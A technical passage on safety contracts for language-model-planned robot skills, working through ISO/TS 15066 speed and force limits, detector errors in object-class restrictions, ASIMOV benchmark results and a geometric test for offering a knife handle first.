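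The robot's mass affects the speed limit much more when the hand is clamped than when it is free. ISO/TS 15066 estimates this mass as the payload plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts, which comes to about 15 kg for a UR10e, a common industrial arm. Replacing the 4 kg arm with a UR10e lowers the limit for a free hand only from 1.4 to 1.35 m/s, because the hand is so light, but it halves the limit for a clamped hand, from 0.26 to 0.13 m/s.

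Published figures for the hand disagree, so a designer should check the inputs before copying a speed. Zanella and colleagues' own table allows a Franka arm to strike a hand at about 2 m/s. The formula gives that speed for a force limit of about 400 N, not 280 N.

The limit also depends heavily on which body part the robot might hit. For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives a force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg. With these values, the 4 kg arm may move at no more than 0.16 m/s. The 0.25 m/s in the example contract is therefore too fast if the robot could hit someone in the face, even with a wooden spoon.

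### Why the formula does not give a speed for a knife

When the pressure limit applies, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a limit calculated for the bare arm is wrong for many objects the arm might hold. For example, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a limit of 0.42 m/s for an impact on the chest, assuming that the robot touches at least 1 cm² of the body. That assumption is false if the gripper is holding a fork. The contract therefore has to set the limit according to the object, which requires a reliable way to identify it.

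The formula has no experimental basis for blades. For an edge that touches the skin along one centimetre and is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is 0.001 cm², which gives a permitted force of 0.38 N and a permitted speed of about 2 millimetres per second. The Mainz researchers, however, used a block 14 millimetres across, with its edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres. Behrens and colleagues cite a classification that counts a contact area of 0.5 cm² as already sharp, so even the rod in the example above lies outside the tested range.

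A knife moving towards a palm at 2 millimetres per second can still cut it. The collision model covers only pushing, but a blade also cuts by sliding. ISO's test methods exclude shearing, and *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, a draft on contact with machines in general, excludes sharp edges and corners.

The standards deal with sharp edges mainly through design. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface. ISO 10218-2 defines a robot application to include the workpieces, so whoever installs the robot has to assess the knife along with the arm. The European edition lists the clauses on grippers and on the design of collaborative applications among those that address the legal requirement on surfaces, edges and angles. The usual order in machine safety is to remove the hazard first, then guard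 against it, and only then warn people. With a knife, that means covering the blade or setting the knife down on the worktop for the person to pick up.

If the robot must hand over a bare knife, the main protection is presenting the handle to the person. Lowering the speed limit from 0.5 m/s to 0.25 m/s also gives the person more time to react, because the robot then takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8 to cover the last 40 centimetres. The designer has to choose the exact limit by judgement and defend it by testing handovers, since it can't be derived from a pain limit.

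The definition of a robot application also includes the task program. An installer cannot assess in advance every sequence that a language-model planner might compose, but can assess the range of calls that the contract permits. This is one of the better reasons to have a contract.

### Commanded and delivered values

The gate compares the force or speed requested in the call with the limit in the contract. But a person near the robot is exposed to the arm's actual motion, which can differ from what the call requested.

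Force arguments are especially easy to misread. Suppose a call sets a wiping skill's pressing force to 5 N, and the arm approaches the table at 0.1 m/s while someone's hand is lying there. By the clamped calculation above, the impact peaks at about 55 N, eleven times the value in the call. The peak comes about 11 milliseconds after first contact, so a controller that adjusts the force 100 times a second has time for only one correction. To keep the impact below 5 N, the arm would have to approach at about 0.009 m/s. A force limit therefore needs an accompanying limit on approach speed.

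A speed controller can also overshoot. If an arm runs 10% too fast while it accelerates, a call for 0.25 m/s produces 0.275 m/s. A designer who has measured the overshoot can lower the contract's limit to leave a margin.

A speed limit has to refer to a particular point on the robot. Controllers usually calculate speed at the tool centre point, which the installer enters and which is often between the fingertips. If a knife sticks out 20 centimetres beyond that point and the wrist turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, the tip of the knife moves sideways at 0.2 m/s while the tool centre point stays still. The elbow can also move faster than the gripper. ISO 10218-2 covers setting the tool centre point and the payload, but an installer normally enters these once, while a kitchen robot picks up a new object every minute.

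The payload setting also affects force limits. Many arms have no force sensor at the fingertips and estimate contact force by subtracting the expected weight of the arm and its load. If the gripper holds a 1 kg pan and the controller is still set for an empty gripper, the estimate is wrong by about 10 N. A monitor that should stop the arm at 15 N may stop it at 5 N or 25 N, depending on the direction of the push.

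Wrong units are dangerous when the number still looks reasonable. The range check rejects a speed of 200 from a planner working in millimetres per second. But MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning package, takes speed as a fraction of each joint's maximum, and a programmer might pass it the 0.2 straight from the call. If the arm's top speed is 2 m/s at the hand, the knife then moves at about 0.4 m/s, although the gate approved 0.2. Angles have the same problem, since 1.5 is almost a right angle in radians but a very slight tilt in degrees. Including the unit in the argument's name, as in `speed_m_per_s`, helps both the planner and the programmer, but only measuring the moving arm will show that the conversion is right.

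The contract has to name the frame of reference, an agreed set of axes, for every argument that has a direction. "At most 5 N along z" limits the downward push if z is the vertical axis of the room. If the skill uses the gripper's axis as z, and the gripper is horizontal, the limit applies to a sideways push and nothing limits the downward one. A range check cannot detect this error because the number is the same in both cases.

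Because of these differences, installers test contact on the real robot. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from a European research project, uses measurements to check that the force and pressure a robot applies stay within the limits for the human body. Each test covers one motion with one tool, so when a planner can choose any value in a range, the tests should include the worst permitted combination, such as the heaviest object at the highest speed allowed for it.

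### Limits that the planner cannot change

Industrial arms also have limits in the controller's safety configuration, which the installer sets and no skill call can change. These limits are safety-rated, meaning that the hardware and software behind them meet a stated level of reliability. A common scale runs from performance level a, the lowest, to e. At level d, dangerous failures must average fewer than one per million hours of operation.

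According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 requires every installation to have a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to at most 250 millimetres per second (0.25 m/s), with level d as the default. (The article describes the annex on these levels as informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative.) This general ceiling equals the knife limit in the example contract, but it does not guarantee painless contact. The calculations above gave lower speeds of 0.16 m/s for the face and, with a heavier arm, 0.13 m/s for a clamped hand.

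Controllers can often enforce more than a single speed limit. Controllers from Universal Robots, which makes the UR10e, can limit speed and force at both the tool and the elbow, and can keep the tool's direction within a cone around a chosen axis. If the arm exceeds a limit, the controller stops it.

However, these limits are coarse. A direction limit that kept the gripper pointing at the floor would stop the robot from thrusting a knife forwards, but would also rule out many ordinary handovers. It restricts only the gripper's direction, and a blade can stick out of the gripper at any angle. Since the controller cannot distinguish a cup from a knife, an installer who wants cups to move at 0.5 m/s must let knives move that fast too.

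The gate can apply the lower limit for knives, but it has no performance level. If it fails, the knife can move as fast as the controller allows. The installer should therefore choose the controller's limit by considering what would happen if the gate let everything through. If the controller has a slower setting that a safety-rated signal can switch on, the robot could use it for every handover, whatever the object.

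Robots can also avoid contact by slowing down and stopping as a person approaches. ISO treats this method more strictly than contact, since its annex on separation distances is normative. In *Safe physical HRI*, an arm moving at 0.42 m/s has to begin stopping when the person is 0.60 metres away. This works while the robot carries the knife across the kitchen, but it cannot protect anyone during the handover, when the person has to reach in and take the handle.

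### Forces chosen by language models

The planner still has to choose values within whatever limits apply. *GenCHiP* (Burns, Jain and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that language models can choose workable forces. A language model wrote programs for a UR5e arm with a force sensor at its wrist. For each movement, the model could specify how stiffly the arm should hold its course and at what force it should stop. The arm could then lower a peg until it touched the surface and slide it sideways until the resistance dropped. The tasks were inserting pegs of three shapes into tight holes, threading a cable through a channel and pulling it out again, and plugging in a waterproof connector. The system did more than three times as well on tasks from one benchmark, and more than four times as well on tasks from another, as it did with commands that specified only positions.

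This comparison shows that position commands alone are a poor interface for tight insertions. It is weaker evidence that the model has good judgement about force, because the prompt listed the expected range for the numbers. Burns and colleagues also found worked examples useful where the right force was hard to infer from the range. The ranges guided the model much as a contract would, but a prompt can't enforce them.

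Two sample programs in *GenCHiP* also show how easily coordinate frames get mixed up. In one, the peg goes down when it moves by −0.01 along z. In the other, a movement of +1 along z is labelled "move down". Both are illustrations, and a human reader can easily tell what they mean, but a controller with one fixed convention would move one of the pegs upwards.

In Sun and colleagues' *ForceHarness*, the model only sets a few values in advance, so the range that the contract allows for each one matters a great deal. A range that is too tight prevents useful work.

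A contract needs a lower limit on grip force as well as an upper one, as the knife handover shows. A 200-gram knife weighs about 2 N. If the friction coefficient between the fingers and the handle is 0.3, two fingers must each press with at least 3.3 N to hold it. A wet handle with half the friction needs 6.7 N, so a robot limited to 5 N for safety would drop the knife. The minimum of 10 N in the example contract leaves some margin for jolts. At the maximum of 25 N, the person has to pull with about 15 N to slide a dry knife free.

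Force limits are harder to set for contact with people, because a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to push on their body with considerable force. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) describes two case studies of safeguards on vision-language models that generate forceful motions. The safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. A cap on force would have a similar effect, because steadying an arm and twisting it can take the same force. A low cap is still right for a kitchen robot that has no reason to push anyone, but a care robot needs separate skills for physical assistance, each with its own force range.

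Cautious speed limits also make robots slower, and Zanella and colleagues quantified this for a Franka arm. If the robot can tell that it might hit only a forearm, and that the forearm is free to move, it may travel at about 1.7 m/s on average. If it has to allow for hitting and trapping a face, the limit is 0.10 m/s, about 6% of the forearm speed. At 0.10 m/s, the robot takes six seconds to pass a cup across 60 centimetres, compared with 2.4 seconds at 0.25 m/s. Most of the lost speed comes from not knowing what the robot might hit, so better tracking of people would recover more of it than a lighter arm would.

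## How can a skill be restricted to certain kinds of object?

A designer can list the object classes that a skill accepts or those it refuses, arrange classes in a hierarchy, or write rules about properties such as sharpness and weight. All of these methods depend on the robot identifying the object correctly. Even a correct class can omit important details, such as whether a cup holds cold tea or boiling water.

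The example contract for `hand_over` has a gap because its reduced speed limit and its handle rule apply only to knives. Scissors are a separate class, so the contract allows the robot to push their points towards someone's palm at 0.5 m/s.

### Lists, hierarchies and properties

A permitted list names every class of object that a skill may handle, such as cup, plate, sponge and spoon, and the gate refuses the rest. A forbidden list names classes such as knife, scissors and lighter, and the gate accepts the rest. The choice matters most for objects the designer never thought of. If neither list includes a mandoline, a vegetable slicer with a blade fixed in a flat frame, the permitted list blocks it but the forbidden list lets the robot hand it to someone. The permitted list also blocks a harmless trivet, so someone has to extend it whenever the household buys something new. That upkeep is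 usually worthwhile for a skill that hands objects to people, because a forgotten entry makes the robot refuse a safe object rather than hand over a dangerous one.

A class hierarchy saves some of the work. Each class has a parent, and a rule about a class also covers everything below it:

```
paring_knife  ->  knife  ->  sharp_tool
butter_knife  ->  knife  ->  sharp_tool
scissors                 ->  sharp_tool
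```

If the handover rule refers to `sharp_tool` instead of `knife`, it also covers scissors. But if the detector returns "mandoline" and the tree has no entry for it, the gate cannot look up its parent and must use a default.

The hierarchy also helps when the detector doesn't assign a high probability to any single label. If it gives an object a 40% chance of being a paring knife, 30% of being a steak knife and 30% of being a spatula, the chance that the object is a knife is 70%, which is enough to apply the knife rule.

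Exceptions are a weak point. A designer may want to let a butter knife move at the normal speed because it is fairly blunt, but a paring knife that the detector mistakes for a butter knife would then move at that speed too. It is safer to apply the strictest rule set for the object's type or any type above it in the tree, even though this makes the robot move butter knives slowly.

Property rules refer directly to what makes an object dangerous. The limits here are only examples:

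```
if sharp(object) is "yes" or "unknown":
    speed <= 0.25
    presented_part is "handle"
if weight(object) > 2 kg:                refuse
if surface_temperature(object) > 50 °C:  refuse
```

The robot can look up some properties in a table of object classes, which lists every paring knife as sharp. Other properties, such as temperature, change over time, so the robot has to measure or infer them.

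| Restriction | Effect on an unlisted mandoline | Effect on an unlisted trivet |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Forbidden list | Allows it without special limits | Allows it |
| Rule on `sharp_tool` in a hierarchy | Depends on the default for unplaced objects | Depends on the same default |
| Property rule that treats unknown as sharp | Applies the knife limits | Applies the knife limits |

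Treating "unknown" as "sharp" is cautious, but it means that no call to hand over the trivet can pass, because the trivet has no handle. The robot needs an alternative in such cases, such as looking from another angle, asking the person, or setting the object down on the worktop. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how robot models respond to risk, similarly criticizes benchmarks that score only whether a model accepts or refuses. It also assesses whether the model should recover by itself or hand control to a human.

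### Where the label comes from

The gate has to take the object's class from the scene record, not from the planner's text. A planner could call a knife a "kitchen tool", perhaps only because the user did, and a gate that checked this phrase against a list of forbidden objects would find no match.

With a hierarchy in place, the path from camera to rule looks like this:

```
detector       label "paring knife", score 0.91, position in the image
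scene record   obj_17: class paring_knife, pose, time last seen
planner        hand_over(obj_17, person_1, 0.4, 15, "handle")
gate           obj_17 -> paring_knife -> knife -> sharp_tool
rule           sharp_tool: speed <= 0.25, so refuse 0.4
```

The detector may be open-vocabulary, meaning that it searches an image for whatever objects the developer names. If the developer leaves out "knife", the detector may miss a knife or label it with another word on the list. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can do the same job. Google's developer guide *Gemini Robotics ER* shows how to use such a model to find objects in an image and how to connect it to a robot's functions. Other software then has to convert each object's position in the image to a position in the room and decide whether the object is new or already has an entry.

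The identifier `obj_17` is deliberately uninformative. A programmer might read the class from a name like `knife_2`, but the name may not match the object's current class. If the detector first labels a knife as a spatula and corrects the label a second later, the record may contain an object called `spatula_1` whose class is knife.

If one model serves as both planner and detector, the developer can run the labelling as a separate request that contains the image but not the user's instruction, so that the wording of the task can't influence the label. However, the model's tendency to misperceive certain things can still affect both requests.

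The gate has no object to look up if the planner's call contains a sentence, such as "pass her the long thing by the sink", instead of an identifier. Vision-language-action models take such sentences as input, converting camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that directs an action model of this kind. Google DeepMind has since released another, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. A designer can require an identifier alongside the sentence and check its class, but the action model may still pick up the wrong object, so the robot has to identify what is in its gripper again before the handover.

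### How detector errors affect the rule

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 calls involve a forbidden object. A good detector used to enforce the restriction might recognise 95% of forbidden objects and raise a false alarm on 3% of permitted ones.

```
forbidden objects    20 × 0.95 = 19 refused       1 passes
permitted objects   980 × 0.03 = about 29 refused
```

A robot that makes 50 calls a day would hand over a forbidden object about once every 20 days and wrongly refuse a permitted one about three times every two days. Of its 48 refusals per 1,000 calls, 29 would be mistakes, because permitted objects are much more common than forbidden ones. A household that sees mostly mistaken refusals may well ask for the check to be switched off.

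The designer can adjust the score at which the detector reports a forbidden object, which trades one error for the other. These settings are invented too:

| Forbidden objects recognised | False alarms on permitted objects | Forbidden objects that pass, per 1,000 calls | Permitted objects refused, per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 0.2 | 98 |
| 95% | 3% | 1 | 29 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4 | 5 |

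The best setting depends on the harm a mistake could cause. Making 98 needless refusals may be acceptable for a skill that hands things to children, but probably not for one that moves things from the table to the dishwasher.

The effect of a detector error also depends on the kind of error. If the detector misses a knife, the scene record has no entry for it, and the reference check refuses any call that names it. If the detector finds the knife but returns no confident label, a permitted list blocks it but a forbidden list doesn't. Only a confident wrong label, such as "spoon", gets a knife past both lists. If half of the forbidden objects that get past a forbidden list have no confident label, a permitted list lets through one forbidden object in 2,000 calls, compared with one in 1,000 for the forbidden list. However, a permitted list also refuses every harmless object that the detector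 can't name. If that happens to 4% of permitted objects, it adds about 39 refusals per 1,000 calls.

Repeated attempts weaken the restriction, because the gate will accept the call if the label is wrong during just one check. If each new look at a knife has an independent 5% chance of missing it, five looks have a 23% chance of at least one miss. The scene record should therefore keep the most dangerous label an object has recently had until there is good evidence against it. Many errors aren't independent, though. A knife half hidden under a tea towel may look like a spoon handle in every frame, and then only a view from another side will help.

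Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, give an example of a model missing one object and inventing another. They asked three models to point to items in a picture of tools. The newest, ER 1.6, correctly found two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pliers. Its predecessor, ER 1.5, missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't in the picture. If that wheelbarrow were entered in a scene record, the reference check could accept a call on an object that doesn't exist. The example is one picture from a product announcement, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur.

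### When class is the wrong variable

A person may be hurt even when the detector identifies an object's class correctly and the gate applies its list correctly, because the danger can come from what is in or on the object. A cup may be full of boiling water, a bottle from a permitted class may contain bleach, and a tray may have a knife lying on it.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that existing rule-based safeguards work well against explicit hazards but struggle when the instruction is innocent and the danger arises from a change in the surroundings. Its example is IS-Bench, a benchmark that contains 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The criticism is right about rules that check only the instruction or a fixed object class, but a rule can still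 catch a changed condition if the scene record contains it. The paper also objects that refusing a call halts the task without removing the hazard. This is harder to answer with a contract, because someone still has to deal with the hazard, for example by letting a hot cup cool.

To support such rules, each entry in the scene record needs more than a class:

```
obj_4   class          mug
        weight         0.60 kg, from the wrist sensor, 3 s ago
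        temperature    unknown
        contents       water, poured by the robot from the kettle, 40 s ago
        on or in it    no other recorded object
```

The source and time of an entry matter as much as its value. Nobody has measured the temperature of this mug, but the robot filled it from a kettle 40 seconds ago, so the gate should treat it as hot. An hour later, the same entry would no longer be a reason to do so. The last line lets the gate check everything that moves with the object, so a tray with a knife on it counts as sharp.

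Weight is the easiest of these properties to measure. Once the robot has lifted an object and is holding it still, the extra downward force at the wrist, divided by 9.8, gives the mass in kilograms. The mug adds about 5.9 N. Since `hand_over` requires the gripper to be holding the object, the weight can be in the scene record before the gate checks the call. A `pick` skill has to rely on an estimate. A kettle might weigh 1 kg empty and 2.7 kg with 1.7 litres of water in it, so a cautious contract uses the full weight. The robot could also lift the kettle a centimetre, read the sensor, and put the kettle back down if it is too heavy.

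An object's temperature is harder to determine. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation from a surface, which works well on a ceramic mug. But polished steel emits little infrared and reflects the room, so a hot steel pan can look much cooler than it is. A vacuum flask is cool on the outside and may hold boiling tea. An ordinary camera can pick up steam or a glowing hotplate, but a pan taken off the hob a minute ago may show neither. The robot's history of what it heated fills some of these gaps, although it doesn't include what people did while the robot was looking elsewhere.

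A container's contents are the hardest property to check. If a mug weighs about 0.6 kg and the robot knows it weighs 0.35 kg when empty, the robot can work out that there is about 0.25 kg of something inside. But weight hardly distinguishes water from bleach, and both can look clear through a plastic bottle. The label shows what the manufacturer put in, but people refill bottles. A contract can reasonably treat the contents as known if the container is sealed and labelled or if the robot filled it itself, and treat every other liquid as unknown.

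A restriction may also need to cover a combination of objects. Handing a closed bottle of bleach to an adult can be acceptable, but pouring bleach into a drinking glass is not. A rule for a `pour` skill therefore has to consider both what is being poured and what it is being poured into, for instance by allowing cleaning products to be poured only into a bucket or a sink.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

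Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. It also tested robot constitutions, which are written rules that a model receives with its task. The highest rate of agreement with the benchmark was 84.3%. A constitution can improve a model's choices, but like a limit in a prompt, it doesn't enforce anything.

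The second version comes closer to an argument contract. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models a picture and a stated limit, and asked them to point to the objects that met it. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and can't lift anything heavier. Other limits concern fragile objects, liquids, loose grains, hot surfaces and warning symbols. The model has to judge all of these from the picture, so it applies a temperature limit by looking for steam or frost.

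The test has 164 pairs, each with a limit and an image. An image generator produced the images. Human raters confirmed that each image contained at least one object that broke the limit, and drew boxes around the forbidden and permitted objects. An answer counts as a violation if any of its points falls inside a forbidden object's box.

Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Material properties accounted for 20% of GPT-5's violations and temperature limits for 10.8%, but these shares don't show how often it failed on each kind of limit.

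38.6% would be the wrong figure to use in place of the 5% miss rate in the earlier arithmetic, because every picture in the test contains a forbidden object and the designers made the scenes difficult. One bad point also spoils an otherwise correct answer, and because the boxes are rectangles, a point on a safe cup in front of a hot pan can count as a violation. The score can also be too lenient, since a model that points to nothing never commits a violation. Even so, the results are a good reason not to base a rule solely on a model's visual judgement of weight or heat.

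When Jindal and colleagues described a scene in words and asked which injury was most likely, the three large models averaged 92.3% accuracy. With video, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5. This suggests that a designer could use a language model to help draft the table that marks mandolines as sharp, have a person check the table before the robot runs, and use sensors to measure the weight and temperature of the particular object.

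In some errors, the model saw the hazard but misapplied the rule. One picture showed a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section, and the rule was to touch nothing hot from friction. The model's written reasoning correctly identified that section as the part to avoid, but the model then gave it as the answer to a question asking for items that satisfied the rule. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a similar pattern in AGENTSAFE, a benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks, where even models with strong perception refused almost none of them.

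Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by training a model to list every object, mark whether each meets the limit, and only then point. After training on 200 examples, the model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models they tested. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so part of the gain may be familiarity with that kind of picture. The method is still close to what a gate does. If the model only fills in each object's properties and ordinary code selects the permitted objects, the mistake with the rope cannot happen in the selection step.

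Google DeepMind's newer documents report progress on this test. Graesser and Xu list "don't handle liquids" and a 20 kg weight limit among the instructions that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 follows better than earlier models. It did substantially better overall than ER 1.5. It was also better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, the general model it is based on, at pointing to permitted objects, but Gemini 3.0 Flash was better at drawing boxes around them. If the scene record stores boxes, a developer who chose the robotics model for its safety scores would get the weaker result on the output that the gate uses.

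Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the information sheet for the July 2026 model, reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions. With that model, Parada introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. These abilities would help with the unlisted mandoline, for which asking is often the best response. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, notes that passing such a test doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A paring knife may belong on the permitted list in a restaurant kitchen but not in a nursery, and whoever is responsible for the site has to make that decision.

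In its information sheet, Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including uses where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Handing over a knife is one such use. The warning also applies when the model only labels objects for the scene record, because the gate depends on those labels.

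## How can "offer the knife handle first" be made checkable?

The robot can measure the angle between the direction the knife's handle points and the direction from the knife to the person's hand. If the angle is small enough, the person gets the handle first. The robot runs this test before the arm moves, using the pose that the motion planner proposes for the end of the handover. So far, the example contract checks only the word "handle", so a faulty skill could receive that word and still finish with the blade towards the person.

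### From a phrase to an angle

Take an arrow of length one, *h*, pointing from the middle of the blade to the middle of the handle, and another, *r*, pointing from the middle of the knife to the person's hand. To get their dot product, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results. For arrows of length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the handle points straight at the hand, 0 if the knife lies crosswise, and −1 if the blade points at the hand. The test is

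```
h · r >= cos(tolerance)
```

With an example tolerance of 30°, the dot product must be at least 0.87. Suppose the hand is 40 cm in front of the knife and 10 cm to the left, so that *r* is (0.97, 0.24, 0). If the handle points straight ahead, *h* is (1, 0, 0) and the dot product is 0.97, an angle of 14°, so the offer passes. If the handle points 20° to the right, *h* is (0.94, −0.34, 0) and the dot product is 0.83, an angle of 34°, so the offer fails.

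The robot calculates all this from estimates, so the planned pose has to meet a stricter limit than the real knife does. Suppose the estimated knife direction can be off by 8° and the estimated hand position by 4 cm. At this distance, the 4 cm error changes the direction to the hand by about 6°.

```
required of the real knife         30°
error in the knife's direction    − 8°
error in the hand's direction     − 6°
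left for the planned pose          16°      cos 16° = 0.96
```

This subtraction covers the worst case, in which both errors are at their maximum and add up. If the errors are independent, a designer could combine them as the square root of 8² + 6², which is 10°, and allow 20°, but the real angle would then occasionally exceed 30°.

The margin shrinks as the hand approaches. At 15 cm, the same 4 cm error amounts to about 15°, which leaves less than 7° for the plan. Below about 11 cm, the two errors together take up the whole 30°, and no planned pose can pass. The robot should therefore settle the orientation before the hand gets close.

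### What the robot has to know

The test needs a model of the knife's parts, an estimate of its pose and the position of the person's hand. For a known knife, the model can be a stored shape with the handle direction marked. For an unfamiliar knife, software has to find the handle and blade in a camera image. It can then calculate the handle direction *h* by subtracting the average position of the blade's points from that of the handle's points and scaling the result to length one. Slightly ragged outlines have little effect on *h*. If the two centres are 12 cm apart and one is off by 1 cm to the side, *h* turns by about 5°.

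*LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) tested part detection on 180 images of 60 household objects. An existing program first marks the parts in an image. A language model then compares the marks with the object's three-dimensional layout, corrects contradictions and labels what is missing. The full system found 97% of knife parts (29 of 30, across 15 images), compared with 90% (27 of 30) for the existing program alone. The marked areas also matched the hand-drawn ones well. The system found only 71% of parts for scissors and 49% for toothbrushes, so a designer who extends the handle rule to scissors can't assume that the detector will do as well.

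The pose estimate has to remain correct after the robot picks up the knife. The robot can calculate the knife's position from its joint angles and the position of the grip, but only if the knife hasn't turned between the fingers. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure et al., 2026) assumes an accurate grip and no slipping. It reports that the resulting errors left some objects slightly misaligned, so people had to make small adjustments. A designer who expects 5° of slip has to subtract that as well, reducing the 16° to 11°.

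The person's hand is the least dependable of the three inputs. In *LLM-Handover*, the person stood in an agreed area and the robot turned the object towards that area. Participants found it unnatural that the robot ignored their movements. Scheidemann and colleagues' four-legged robot tracks the hand with an onboard camera and keeps adjusting the object to match, but the camera could see the hand at the start of only 37 of 85 handovers.

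The contract therefore has to specify what happens when *r* is unknown. The robot could wait until it sees a hand, or use the direction to the person's body with a larger allowance for error. A visible hand can also move, so a monitor has to repeat the test during the motion. If the hand shifts 20 cm sideways from a point 40 cm away, *r* turns by 27°.

### When the robot confuses the two ends

The worst failure occurs if the detector swaps the blade and handle labels, which reverses the estimated *h*. If the blade points straight at the person, the true dot product is −1, but the robot calculates +1, the best possible score. The gate accepts this dangerous offer and would refuse the correct one. If the skill also uses *h* to decide how to turn the knife, it will turn the blade towards the person and then pass its own test.

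Tulbure and colleagues describe this error for a screwdriver. If the first program labels the shaft as the handle, the language model can't correct the label from the geometry, and the handle and shaft labels end up reversed.

Direction estimates can fail badly even when most are accurate. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoFar*, trained a model that takes an object's three-dimensional shape and a phrase, such as the "handle" direction of a knife, and returns an arrow of length one. They tested it on 128 varied objects. Converted from percentages, the results of their largest version were:

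| Error in the predicted direction | Objects |
|---|---|
| Up to 5° | 84 |
| 5° to 15° | 9 |
| 15° to 30° | 7 |
| 30° to 45° | 4 |
| More than 45° | 24 |

Most predictions were off by either less than 15° or more than 45°. Allowing for an error of 45° instead of 15° would cover only 11 more objects, and it would exceed the 30° tolerance. The table doesn't show how many of the 24 errors above 45° were reversals. When Qi and colleagues added noise, random rotations and views from one side only, the number of errors above 45° rose to 33.

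Scheidemann and colleagues built a system that generates pictures of a hand using an object and fits the object's real shape to each picture. Of 140 results, 16 were unusable, 12 of them because of a bad fit. They found that some objects whose shape gave few clues to their orientation, such as phones, bottles and staplers, ended up turned by 180°.

Mistaking the blade for the handle is a 180° error, which no tolerance can absorb, so the robot needs a second source of evidence about which end is which. It could fit a stored knife shape to the depth image, run a part detector on the colour image, and refuse the handover if the two results disagree. For illustration, suppose each method reverses the ends in 2% of cases and their errors are independent. Both would be wrong together once in 2,500 handovers. They would disagree in about 4% of handovers, and the robot would then have to look again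 or ask. The real gain would be smaller, because an all-steel knife could mislead both methods at once.

### The grip has to be right at pick-up

A knife can pass the angle test while the robot's fingers are wrapped around the handle. The handle points at the person, but they can't take it. To leave the handle free, the robot has to hold the knife by the blade, and it makes that choice when it picks the knife up. The contract for `hand_over` therefore implies a condition on an earlier skill:

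```
pick(object, grip_part, purpose)

  if class(object) is knife and purpose is "hand_over":
      grip_part is "blade"
      the planned grip leaves at least 9 cm of the handle free
```

The `purpose` argument is needed because a planner that issues one call at a time may not have written the handover call yet. The planner may omit the argument or get it wrong, so `hand_over` still needs its own check of the grip. A refusal at that point is safe but wasteful, since the robot has to put the knife down and pick it up again.

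Grip planners don't leave the handle free by default. In *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality*, Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues (2020) used software that considers only stability to simulate 100 grips on each of five objects. More than 66% of the grips on a mustard bottle covered at least some of the area a person needs to hold, as did more than 73% of the grips on each of the other objects, which included scissors and a screwdriver.

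They then had 22 people take the objects from a robot and use them at once, in 660 trials. Half of the trials used the most stable grip, and half used one chosen to leave free the part the person needed to hold. People reached for the object equally quickly with both grips, but with the second they finished their task sooner and adjusted the object less. The experimenters put each object into the robot's hand themselves, so errors in picking up did not affect the result. The trials measured convenience, but with a real knife, a person adjusting their hold could touch the blade.

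Many systems treat a free handle as a preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContactHandover*, predict where people will touch an object and score each possible grip as

```
score = 0.5 × stability − 0.5 × share of the person's contact area blocked
```

A grip on the handle with stability 0.9 that blocks 60% of the contact area scores 0.15. A grip on the blade that blocks none of it scores higher (0.25) if its stability is 0.5, but lower (0.125) if its stability is 0.25. Trading stability against blocked area in this way is sensible for a spoon. For a knife, the contract should first discard every grip that blocks the handle and only then compare stability.

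In simulation with 27 objects, *ContactHandover* succeeded in 68.5% of handovers. A handover counted as a success if the person could see and reach more than half of the usual contact area. The rate fell to 63.0% without the grip scoring and to 51.1% with a random final orientation. Wang and colleagues point out that the scoring hardly helps if every stable grip is on the handle, as with a knife. A contract with a strict rule would then refuse the pick-up, and the robot could ask the person to take the knife from the worktop.

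Checking only which part the robot holds can also miss a bad approach direction. *Leveraging Semantic and Geometric Information for Zero-Shot Robot-to-Human Handover* (2024) notes that some earlier systems restrict where the robot grips an object without considering the direction of the grip. A gripper could hold the blade correctly while its wrist lies alongside the handle, where the person's fingers need to go. The example rule therefore also requires free length on the handle.

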